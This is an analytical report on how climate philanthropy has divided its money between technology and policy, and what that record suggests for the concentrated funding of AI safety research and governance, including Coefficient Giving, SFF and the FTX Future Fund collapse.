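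The emissions cuts so far are tiny by comparison. Rondo, one of Catalyst's companies, stores renewable electricity as heat for factories. It opened a large commercial project at a Californian oil company's site in October 2025, and in early 2026 it began building a 100-megawatt-hour heat battery for a chemical plant in Germany. If the German battery replaces gas, runs on clean power, and fills and empties once a day, it will cut emissions by roughly 8,000 tons a year. Rondo would need about 60,000 batteries of that size to reach 500 million tons. Solar power was also tiny for decades before it grew quickly, so Rondo's small start doesn't mean it will fail.

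By October 2026, specialist climate funds were on course for their worst fundraising year since 2015, the year Gates announced Breakthrough. In *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*, Rozmaryn (2026) welcomed this because ordinary investors were now investing heavily in the same technologies. Fervo's stock market listing fits that view. But investors who buy shares in Fervo now that it has working wells may still refuse to fund a new company's first plant, so philanthropic money could make more difference there.

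## How the money has been split, according to the tracking data

Breakthrough Energy's split between technology and policy covers only one group of donors. Two main sets of figures cover climate donors as a whole. Nisbet sorted the grants that 19 large foundations made in the United States from 2011 to 2015 by purpose, and ClimateWorks has published worldwide estimates almost every year since 2020. Neither source separates technology development from policy advocacy, but together they narrow the range of possible splits.

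### American grants from 2011 to 2015

Nisbet's database has 2,502 grants worth $556.7 million. Most of the foundations fund many causes, so he searched their records for terms such as "climate", "coal", "nuclear" and "carbon capture". For the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks, he included every American grant he could find. He drew up categories from the foundations' strategy papers and programme descriptions, then assigned each grant to one according to its main purpose. His article reports no test of whether a second person would have sorted the grants the same way.

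| Purpose | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilising the public | 151.5 | 27.2% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25.2% |
| Other climate policy, and adapting to climate change | 91.4 | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13.0% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12.5% |
| Cleaner transport | 21.0 | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon energy | 10.5 | 1.9% |

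The communication grants included $46.6 million to promote renewable energy. Counting that money, renewables and efficiency received about a third of the total. Gunther (2018), in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*, quotes Nisbet's description of a "very strong, long-standing technology bias towards renewables and efficiency". Nisbet meant that donors preferred some technologies to others, not that they neglected technology altogether.

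In the last row of the table, $8.4 million went to making natural gas production cleaner and safer rather than to neglected technologies. Carbon capture received $1.3 million, and foundations spent $573,000 promoting research budgets and $100,000 promoting the government's role in innovation. No grant promoted nuclear power, and the Park Foundation gave $175,000 to groups that opposed it.

Direct spending on technology was also small. Nisbet found $8.8 million for research on renewables and efficiency, but he doesn't say how much of it was engineering rather than policy analysis. Even if all of it was engineering, the total for technology was only $10.4 million, or 1.9 percent, including the carbon capture grants and three small items for manufacturing research, an innovation prize and cleaner methods in the fossil fuel industry. The $52.2 million that Nisbet could classify only as general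 support for clean energy may also include some technical work.

Innovation advocacy received even less. The $673,000 for research budgets and the government's role was 0.1 percent of the total. The share rises to 0.5 percent if we add another $712,000 for promoting public and private investment in clean energy, and all of the carbon capture money. By comparison, foundations spent $42.2 million opposing coal.

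Advocacy for carbon pricing received almost as little money as advocacy for research budgets. After the Senate gave up on cap and trade, the 19 foundations spent only about $740,000 over five years promoting carbon taxes and permit trading. Economists had recommended combining a carbon price with support for research, but American donors funded very little advocacy for either.

The figures for innovation advocacy are probably somewhat too low, because broad grants to groups that did this work could have paid for it without appearing under that heading. Two such groups, the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Clean Air Task Force, received $10.3 million and $8.5 million from these foundations. Both also did a good deal of other work, so the whole $18.8 million should not be counted as innovation advocacy.

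### How complete Nisbet's figures are

Four funders, the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Kresge and MacArthur, supplied 52 percent of the money, which worries critics of foundations' power. Nisbet's list of twenty recipient organisations adds up to $230.4 million, or 41 percent of the money, although he writes that they received more than half. The Sierra Club alone received $48.9 million, much of it for its campaign against coal plants.

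The ranking of funders doesn't show where all the money came from, because the Energy Foundation was passing on other donors' money. Packard ranks tenth, with $23.5 million, but Nisbet separately records that it gave ClimateWorks $298.7 million to regrant. He left such transfers out of the total, which avoids counting the same money twice when ClimateWorks gives it to a campaign group.

Nisbet's data on several large funders are missing or incomplete. The Sea Change Foundation, one of the original supporters of the Design to Win strategy, published too little about its grants for him to include it. He had ClimateWorks' American grants for only two of the five years, and Bloomberg's for 2012 and 2013. He recorded $23.7 million from Bloomberg, although he cites an estimate that Michael Bloomberg gave $164 million to fight coal plants between 2011 and 2017. If Nisbet had found more of this money,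 the share for technology would probably have been even smaller.

Other omissions could raise the share slightly. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities* notes that some donors outside the sample supported groups that promoted nuclear power. One was the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which gave millions to the Breakthrough Institute and helped pay for Nisbet's study. So the finding of no nuclear grants applies only to the 19 foundations in the sample.

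The sample also covers a modest part of the field. *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) estimated that spending to fight climate change was probably $600 million to $1.2 billion a year. The grants in Nisbet's sample average $111 million a year, roughly a tenth to a fifth of that, though Gunther's figure includes work outside the United States.

### The growth in giving since 2019

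Foundation giving for climate mitigation has since grown much larger. Esmaeili and colleagues report the worldwide figures up to 2023, and Menon and Dooley give the figure for 2024.

| Year | Foundation giving ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 4.2 |
| 2023 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 6.0 |

ClimateWorks collects data from more than 90 foundations and adds public records. It counts money when a foundation pays it out, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years appears as $5 million a year. This keeps large pledges from distorting the series. In 2018, for example, 29 foundations promised $4 billion over five years, according to *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)* in Issues in Science and Technology. Counting pledges instead of payments would have produced a large jump that year.

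The yearly growth rates are less reliable than the overall rise. *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) reports ClimateWorks' estimate that foundation giving grew 12 percent in 2022, but the revised figures in the table imply 24 percent. Menon and Dooley put the growth in 2024 at 30 percent, which implies that ClimateWorks has lowered its 2023 figure to about $4.6 billion. Better tracking may also account for some of the long-term growth, but it could explain the whole tripling only if most of the foundations' early giving had gone uncounted.

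These totals leave out money for adapting to climate change, which Nisbet included. They also leave out gifts from individuals, estimated at $5 billion to $11 billion in 2023. With those gifts included, mitigation received about 2.1 percent of all giving worldwide in 2024, according to ClimateWorks.

Most of the money stays in rich countries. From 2019 to 2023, foundations gave $5.2 billion for work in the United States and $2.05 billion for work in Europe, together more than 60 percent of the money aimed at a single country or region. In 2024 the share was over 70 percent. Groups based in the United States and Europe received at least 75 percent of all the money, including some intended for poorer countries. This pattern could reflect support for technology development in American and European laboratories, since cheaper equipment helps buyers everywhere, or efforts to change American laws.

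### A low and a high estimate for technology

The 2024 edition of ClimateWorks' report sorts grants by sector, such as transport or forests, and by "enabling strategy", such as public engagement. A grant to develop a better solar cell and a grant to lobby for a solar subsidy could both appear under clean electricity. The data therefore don't directly show how funding was split between technology and policy, but we can use them to set rough limits on each share.

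Esmaeili and colleagues give the average yearly funding for 15 sectors and strategies in each region from 2019 to 2023. Adding up the regions gives the totals below, in millions of dollars. The grouping is a judgement based on ClimateWorks' definitions.

| Group | What it contains | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly advocacy | Public engagement 382; governance, diplomacy and legal work 295; opposing fossil fuels 188 | 865 | 25% |
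| Concerned with equipment, so could be either | Clean electricity 385; carbon removal 172; transport 139; buildings 116; methane and similar pollutants 85; industry 79 | 976 | 28% |
| Cannot be classified | Other strategies 415; general support for organisations 384; forests 286; food and farming 250; finance 223; cities 96 | 1,654 | 47% |
| Total | | 3,495 | 100% |

The total is about 7 percent higher than the $3.28 billion a year implied by ClimateWorks' own five-year figure of $16.4 billion. Rounding probably explains only part of the difference. The percentages use the higher total, but using the lower one would change them by at most about three points.

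In the low estimate, carbon removal counts as technology development and the rest of the equipment group counts as advocacy. In the high estimate, the whole group counts as technology development.

| | Low estimate for technology | High estimate for technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology development | 172 (5%) | 976 (28%) |
| Policy advocacy | 865 + 976 − 172 = 1,669 (48%) | 865 (25%) |
| Cannot be classified | 1,654 (47%) | 1,654 (47%) |

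The true figure is probably much closer to the low estimate. ClimateWorks' definition of clean electricity includes reforming utilities, connecting renewables to the grid and extending access to energy, and most of that is policy or deployment work. In transport, its main example is the Drive Electric Campaign, whose 240 partner organisations use policy, investment and market pressure to try to speed up the adoption of electric vehicles, which carmakers already sell.

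Nisbet's data allow a rough check of technology's 5 percent share. Research made up about 6 percent of the grants for renewables and efficiency in his data. If the same is true of the $804 million in the equipment group that didn't go to carbon removal, the technology total grows by about $50 million and its share rises to 6 percent.

Even 5 percent could be too high, because ClimateWorks counts tree planting as carbon removal, along with machines that take carbon dioxide from the air, and some of the money paid for advocacy by groups such as Carbon180. The figure could be too low if much of the unclassified money went to laboratories. "Other strategies" covers innovation and general climate research as well as health, justice and lifestyles, and the food money could include research on alternatives to meat. General support can pay for almost anything, and Menon and Dooley note that funders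 label it inconsistently. A few projects, such as the MethaneSAT satellite, would be hard to classify even with perfect records.

### Why company investments distort the comparison

The split looks very different if we include investments in companies. Investors put $40.5 billion into climate technology companies in 2025, according to *Global climate tech investment grows in 2025* (McDonnell, 2026). That is 87 percent of the combined total when added to the $6 billion that foundations gave the year before. Combining the two would make donors seem to strongly favor technology, even though most of the money was invested rather than donated.

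Investment figures can count the same dollar several times, because an investor hopes to get the money back with a profit and can then invest it again, whereas a donor gives up the whole amount of a grant. Investment figures also include deals that have little to do with philanthropy. The largest in 2025 was $1.6 billion for a state-backed Chinese fusion company, equal to more than a quarter of a year's foundation giving.

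Much of the money also goes to companies that have finished their early research. Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reports that funding rounds from the third main round onwards raised $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Investment in carbon removal companies fell by nearly half from 2025. Including this money in the tracking data would make philanthropic funding for carbon removal appear to have fallen, even if every donor had kept giving the same amount.

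Breakthrough Energy Ventures is harder to classify because its investors also have a climate purpose. The $3.5 billion it had raised by 2025 comes to about $350 million a year when spread over ten years. Including it would raise the low estimate for technology from 5 to about 14 percent. One wealthy group's fund would then account for most of philanthropy's apparent spending on technology.

It would be better to count only what the investor gives up. Suppose a foundation lends $10 million to a start-up at 2 percent interest when other lenders would charge 8 percent. Its gift is about $600,000 a year, plus the cost of any extra risk. Donors rarely publish enough detail to calculate this, so it is safer to count investments separately.

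Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance Snapshot 2026* (2026) is too broad to show how foundations divide their money between technology and policy. It tracks more than $2 trillion of climate finance for 2024 but puts philanthropies in an "other" category with institutional investors, funds and unknown sources. $6 billion from foundations is about 0.3 percent of that total.

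### Did donors neglect technology?

For 2011 to 2015, the data support the critics on innovation advocacy. Foundations that believed in leverage had the same reason to lobby for research as for renewable standards, but they gave only $573,000 to promoting research budgets and put almost all their money into other causes. The small amount they gave to laboratories is easier to defend, since all the grants in Nisbet's sample together would have added only about 2 percent to federal energy research.

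Nisbet had found the same pattern in an earlier review of $368 million in grants that the Design to Win funders made between 2008 and 2011. Little of that money went to nuclear power or carbon capture. The critics were also right that donors mostly ignored these two technologies, though the technologies' later record, especially on cost, makes it less clear that donors missed a great opportunity. The case for larger research budgets is stronger than the case for funding these two technologies, because it doesn't depend on any one technology succeeding.

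Funding for carbon removal is the clearest sign of change since 2019. Carbon removal received about $60 million a year for work in the United States alone, while carbon capture received $1.3 million over the five years that Nisbet studied. The comparison is inexact because carbon removal and carbon capture are different, and some of the $60 million may have paid for trees. Still, foundations had begun to support methods that would matter more in 2050 than in 2030, as ClimateWorks had decided to do in 2017.

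Donors gave more to nearly every sector. Funding to cut emissions from steel, cement and other materials rose from $45 million in 2019 to $130 million in 2023, but its share of foundation giving stayed between 2 and 3 percent. The share for clean electricity, the donors' favourite sector, rose from 11 percent to 13 or 14 percent. The sector received $840 million in 2024, compared with an average of about $370 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

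New donors contributed to the growth, but not all of them brought a new strategy. The Bezos Earth Fund gave ClimateWorks $50 million, partly for research on cutting transport emissions and partly to build demand and public support for cleaner cement and steel, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant makers urged to stay focused on climate change*. Founders Pledge favours neglected technologies, but its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) puts its grants for 2025 at roughly $40 million, less than 1 percent of what foundations gave in 2024.

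Funding for nuclear power is even harder to track. Nisbet noticed the start of a shift after his data ended, when Hewlett gave $850,000 to a group working on energy policies that might appeal to the centre-right, including advanced reactors and carbon capture. But ClimateWorks' 2024 categories have no separate entry for nuclear power, so a large increase could go unnoticed.

The biggest uncertainty is how individual donors split their money. They may give more than all the foundations combined, and ClimateWorks does not break down their donations by purpose. If a tenth of their 2023 donations went to technology, that would be $500 million to $1.1 billion, roughly three to six times the low estimate of foundations' technology funding.

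## The influence of a few large funders in climate and AI safety

Four funders supplied about half the money in Nisbet's sample of American climate grants. AI safety funding is more concentrated, with a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supplying roughly 70 percent of the known total in 2025. A funder of that size influences a field even without giving orders, because smaller donors adopt its plans, and campaigners and researchers learn which proposals are likely to be funded.

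### The Funders Table and its outsiders

Climate donors shared a plan, Design to Win, and a pooled fund, ClimateWorks. From 2012 they also had the Funders Table, whose meetings grew to last a week within a couple of years, according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*.

The members could still make their own funding decisions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) reports that donors don't often adopt ClimateWorks' recommendations. But many of the same people and organisations kept reappearing. Chris DeCardy, for example, helped found ClimateWorks while working at Packard and later ran it for a time. Many of ClimateWorks' largest grants in the late 2010s went to regranting bodies close to its own funders, such as the Energy Foundation and the European Climate Foundation.

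Morena, the critic of the Paris funders, said that a group with a different strategy could find it very hard to get money: "You have to be validated by everyone, basically." Larry Kramer of Hewlett said that nobody loved the network's reputation as an insiders' club and that it hurt the funders' work. The grant lists fit Morena's description, but they would look much the same if the funders kept choosing these groups for their good work.

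Groups that depend on a few funders also have reason to withhold criticism. Nearly every respondent to a Nonprofit Quarterly survey of the field suggested that foundations find it almost impossible to get honest feedback. Dowie's sources alleged open warnings at the Energy Foundation, but the hope of a renewal can keep grantees quiet without any threat.

ClimateWorks faced a related problem in 2021, when it tried to reach beyond its usual grantees by inviting climate-justice groups to propose projects for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many of these groups oppose carbon removal because they fear it will prolong fossil fuel production and put new plants in poor neighbourhoods. ClimateWorks had widened the range of applicants without giving them a say in the goal. It met some of the critics afterwards, and they came away frustrated.

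### One plan or many

Coordination can save grantees a lot of work. If ten foundations each write their own strategy, a charity that needs money from all of them has to serve ten plans at once. This point comes from *Letting Go*, a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article by Kristi Kimball and Malka Kopell, who worked at Hewlett. The article mostly argues against central planning, but it praises the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which raised $81 million from other donors for three of its grantees in 2008. Those donors all accepted the charities' own business plans and a single set of reporting requirements.

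Shared data also helps donors find gaps, since they can't tell what is neglected without knowing what everyone else funds. Newcomers want advice too, and in 2019 ClimateWorks spun off the Climate Leadership Initiative, which guides wealthy donors for free. Kramer said many of these donors didn't want to build a large organisation of their own.

Funding is also concentrated for a practical reason. Large foundations must pay out tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and few environmental groups can absorb grants of that size. Rachel Pritzker and Ted Nordhaus made this point in Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* (2018). Both had long criticised the big foundations for neglecting technologies such as nuclear power, so they had little reason to defend the foundations. They didn't think giving more to existing small groups like their own would be enough, and wanted donors to build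 new institutions that could reach other constituencies. They also blamed the demand for measurable results. Some foundations made staff estimate the emissions each grant would avoid, which favoured safe, short-term projects.

Kimball and Kopell take their main warning from Hewlett's education programme. In 2001 Hewlett decided to raise achievement in California's schools through state policy alone. By 2008 the governor and other elected officials had promised reform, but the state ran into a budget crisis, and Hewlett had no other way to reach its goal. Several promising local programmes had appeared in the meantime, but none fitted the strategy.

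*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) compares cap and trade with health reform, as Skocpol later did, but draws a less confident lesson. The health campaign may have won mainly through "dumb luck", and a tactic that works once may fail the next time because opponents adapt. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to support many organisations and strategies, expect most to fail, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest period they can. They also advise funders to assess how well an organisation adapts instead of scoring each of its campaigns.

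Whether this advice works depends on how closely the campaigns' chances of success are linked. Suppose a campaign has a 10 percent chance of success with $10 million and a 2 percent chance with $1 million. If a funder splits $10 million equally among ten independent campaigns, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 percent. If all ten need the same Senate majority, it could be as low as 2 percent. ClimateWorks' campaigns for a treaty and an American law were linked in much the same way.

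One large funder can in principle diversify its grants as well as ten small ones, but its grants may be less independent than they look. People who work in the same office and read the same strategy papers are likely to share assumptions. Staff interviewed for the case study of ClimateWorks' early years called the organization a "Silicon Valley echo chamber".

### The exchange of 2019

In Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* (2019), Nisbet argued that a few hundred trustees, families and individuals were coming to exercise global power "in a manner that is accountable to no one". He thought philanthropists were likely to overtake national governments in setting the climate agenda. He accepted that freedom from scrutiny had let foundations take bold risks and stick with them for years, but argued that it had also encouraged groupthink and that some funders had met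 fair criticism with open hostility. Scholars and nonprofit journalists, who might have examined the funders, often relied on them for money. Nisbet himself received money from the Nathan Cummings Foundation, so at least one donor was willing to pay for scrutiny.

Two funders replied to Nisbet in *Climate Philanthropy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. One of them, Jorgen Thomsen of the MacArthur Foundation, agreed that the field needed more kinds of technology but thought Nisbet greatly exaggerated the field's power. The foundations had pledged $4 billion over five years, while the UN's climate scientists wanted the world to invest $2.4 trillion in energy every year. Fossil fuel producers, airlines and utilities had outspent environmental and clean energy groups on lobbying by ten to one.

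Pritzker, who also replied, confirmed from her own experience that funders had favoured a narrow set of tools. But she thought foundations often followed their grantees' priorities, and she pointed out that large foundations had not funded the Green New Deal. That isn't entirely accurate, because Open Society and Packard gave money to the Sunrise Movement, which campaigned for it. Her earlier article with Nordhaus gave better evidence. In 2017 the Natural Resources Defense Council got only 16 percent of its revenue from foundations, and the Environmental Defense Fund 28 percent. Members and individual donors supplied most of the rest.

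The replies are convincing about governments, which control far more money than foundations and have powers that foundations lack, but less convincing about the campaign groups. Nearly all the foundation grants to those two organisations were restricted to particular projects, so foundations could determine which projects went ahead even with a 16 percent share. A small group without a large membership is much less able to refuse such grants.

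### What Bezos and other new donors changed

By March 2022, two years after Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion, his Earth Fund had granted $1.4 billion, more than ClimateWorks had given in fourteen years. Bezos hired from the existing climate philanthropy network, though he had enough money to build a rival one. Charlotte Pera left ClimateWorks to become a senior official at the fund, and the fund's chief executive, Andrew Steer, came from the World Resources Institute, a ClimateWorks grantee.

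The Bezos Earth Fund's first grants included $100 million for each of five big environmental groups. Jacqueline Patterson, then at the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, heard that a handful of environmental-justice groups would get just $2 million each. She and others objected, and the fund made a much larger offer. Two funds that support such groups received $43 million each, and the NDN Collective, an Indigenous organisation, received $12 million. Bezos could change the grants within weeks because he had so few people to consult, and for the same reason the critics had to rely on his goodwill.

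Other new funders slightly widened the range of groups that received climate money. In 2021 two Rockefeller heirs started the Equation Campaign, which supports groups fighting pipelines and new drilling, and some of its grantees had never received a grant before. MacKenzie Scott gave $125 million to climate work in 2020, but her recipients included the Energy Foundation and the European Climate Foundation.

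### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the broadest list of AI safety funders. The list includes Manifund itself, which runs a website where donors and advisers fund projects in public. The table shows the bulletin's figures for November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
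| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with donors in several countries | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 for Moskovitz too | 35 | 64 |
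| Lightcone Commons | Runs similar rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund with its successor | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, Coefficient's share was 72 percent in 2025 and will fall to 54 percent in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The 2025 figure comes from two public grant lists, which omit some grants and may include work outside AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and support for people entering the field), which would make its share 69 percent.

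The totals for 2026 are much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of its AI grants, and without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring material it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers causes such as animal welfare. SFF funds other causes too, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates, based on grantees' websites, that 86 percent of its 2025 money went to AI.

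The table also understates how much depends on one fortune. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026 and planned to put about $5 million into the first Lightcone round. Adding these brings his share to 56 percent. Coefficient also influences how other people give. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads some of its AI grantmaking, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient was advising dozens of other funders, some with billions to give.

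The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the big AI safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from recently convinced donors. One later exception is the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years through the GTR fund.

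The table leaves out most company and government spending, including what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be large. The companies' joint AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. The fund now seems to be winding down. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. The gift will presumably cost Nvidia less than that, since it makes the chips.

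Governments also fund institutes with their own researchers, and some of these institutes make grants. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The institute doesn't publish how much each backer gave, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money is public. In the United States, two federal agencies are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on controlling and understanding AI systems.

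### Research or governance?

It is hard to say how much of this money pays for technical AI safety research and how much for AI governance work. Coefficient's total of over $1 billion for 2026 combines technical research, security and fieldbuilding, and Coefficient gives no separate figure for governance. Three of its grants put a rough minimum of $240 million on technical work. It approved $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety.

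Two other measures count events and staff instead of money. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that technical work made up about 60 percent of the field's recorded events from 2024 to 2026, but an event can be a small project or a huge one. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts staff, but it relies on its author's guesses about what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and it includes Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Manifund also runs a database of $3.5 billion in grants, but AI assigned most of the subject labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Technical research probably receives more money than governance, but no one can say with confidence how much more.

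### What the funders and their critics say

Coefficient says it is limited more by staff than by money. It expects new donors and wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the money when it comes. To move faster, it now requires only one person besides the investigator to approve a typical grant, and it approved funding for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Having fewer approvers gives individual staff more freedom to follow their own judgement but leaves fewer people to catch mistakes.

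A reader who has assessed grants for SFF questioned the staff shortage in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient couldn't hire temporary assessors as SFF does. Muehlhauser replied that some good groups have gaps because they want a wider range of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's. Other groups fall below Coefficient's standard or are waiting for its staff to assess them. In giving the first reason, he largely concedes the critics' point, since it means that groups struggle to become less dependent on Coefficient even when they try. Another commenter thought an earlier grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and wanted Coefficient to reflect on it publicly before hiring more of the field's talent.

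The source of a donor's wealth matters too. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is its stake in a company that AI governance groups want to regulate. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

A version of Morena's complaint applies to SFF's grantmaking in 2026. SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants, and early messages said the panel could approve or veto them. SFF's managers later said that this was wrong and that the advice wasn't binding. FAR.AI, a research group, was one of the four panel members named. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists SFF, Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences among FAR.AI's main supporters. A grantee was therefore commenting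 on other groups that wanted money from the same fund, although outside advice may improve decisions.

SFF also withdrew a grant recommendation that October because of the recipient's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Funders are entitled to do this, and the statements may well have justified it, but the withdrawal could still make other grantees more careful about what they say in public.

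Small independent funders can find projects that large ones miss. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four people with their own budgets gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it is weak evidence about the average small grant. But having many funders brings back the duplication that the Energy Foundation's founders wanted to avoid. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funders. Lightcone Commons now imports applications from several other sites, which spares applicants some of this work without donors having to agree on a strategy.

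### When a large donor leaves

McKnight, one of ClimateWorks' three founding donors, left after four years, unhappy that it had no seat on the board. Hewlett seriously considered leaving too, but stayed. ClimateWorks' income still fell from $170 million in 2012 to $54 million in 2015 as it turned from making grants to advising foundations that made their own. Foundation giving for the climate kept growing over the longer period, so the change hurt ClimateWorks much more than the field. Breakthrough's withdrawal in 2025 was more dangerous for energy innovation groups because fewer donors supported them.

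AI safety had a worse shock in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had supplied its money. The fund had opened that February. Its staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy managers later tried to recover money from some groups that had received grants. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply to it for funding, which helped them but probably made the field more dependent on one donor.

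The Long-Term Future Fund declined more slowly. Until 2024, it made 100 to 200 small grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million. Its public records show only 20 grants in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has taken over much of the small-grant work and had made more than 1,200 grants by November. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, so researchers who apply there may still depend indirectly on Coefficient.

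If the plans for 2026 hold, funders other than Coefficient will give about $850 million, much more than the whole field received in 2025. But Coefficient's grantees are growing too. Redwood's new grant alone averages more than $35 million a year, over half of what SFF expects to give all its grantees in 2026.

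## What climate giving can teach AI safety funders

Many AI safety funders face much the same choice as climate donors and pay for both technical research and governance work. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund gave $11.1 million in its first nine months to 18 organisations, whose work ranged from engineering to advocacy.

### Why funders pay for both

*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, explains why Coefficient Giving funds both technical and policy work. Like economists who study clean technology, Berger and Oehlsen start from a market failure, in which safety matters enormously to society but companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to pay for it. They want technical safeguards, such as methods for controlling AI systems, and legal ones, such as rules requiring large developers to adopt safety practices. Because experts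 disagree about how fast AI will advance and which policies would help, Coefficient tries several approaches at once and funds people who disagree with each other. For example, it has supported two groups whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

This is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't show how much a funder should spend on each kind of work. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to act on the view that better AI systems had made technical safety research more productive.

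The same article explains why money from one donor can't always replace money from another in policy work. A conservative group is more persuasive if it has conservative funders, and a group working on European law benefits from having European funders. Researchers have less reason to care who funds them, so a donor who would be a liability to a policy group may still be useful to a laboratory.

ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares its grants to venture capital. A niche policy proposal may be ignored or may influence national governments, so the fund accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. Funders rarely put numbers on the chance of success. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling and conversations with colleagues, though they may estimate a bill's chance of getting through Congress.

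### Two comparisons with the climate movement

Campos and Schiff compare AI safety with several social movements in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They argue that the founders of AI safety treated it mainly as a technical problem for researchers, while climate campaigners presented climate change early on as a social problem. AI safety therefore never built a mass movement and can't use tactics that depend on one. For example, a movement's radical groups can sometimes make companies more willing to negotiate with its moderate ones by threatening something worse, although scholars debate how often this helps.

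*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, similarly argues that AI governance has plenty of proposals but no broad movement behind them. The essay also warns against treating adaptation as surrender, as climate campaigners did for years. In AI, adaptation would mean helping society cope with dangerous systems as well as trying to prevent them.

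Both works echo Skocpol's explanation for the defeat of cap and trade, but a mass movement might not want what safety funders want. The essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and only 27 percent about AI systems going rogue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote in the midterm elections. Legislators could respond with rules about jobs or electricity prices. Berger and Oehlsen are typically sceptical of regulation that does little about the worst risks, so a funder could help build a movement and end up opposing its bills.

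Neither work compares the results of research and policy grants in the two fields. The five lessons below are inferences from the climate record, and evidence for them from AI safety is still limited.

### Campaign for public research money

Public energy research budgets are so much larger than climate philanthropy that a small percentage increase in them can provide more money than a large gift to a laboratory. This suggests that AI safety funders should campaign for public research money as well as funding researchers directly.

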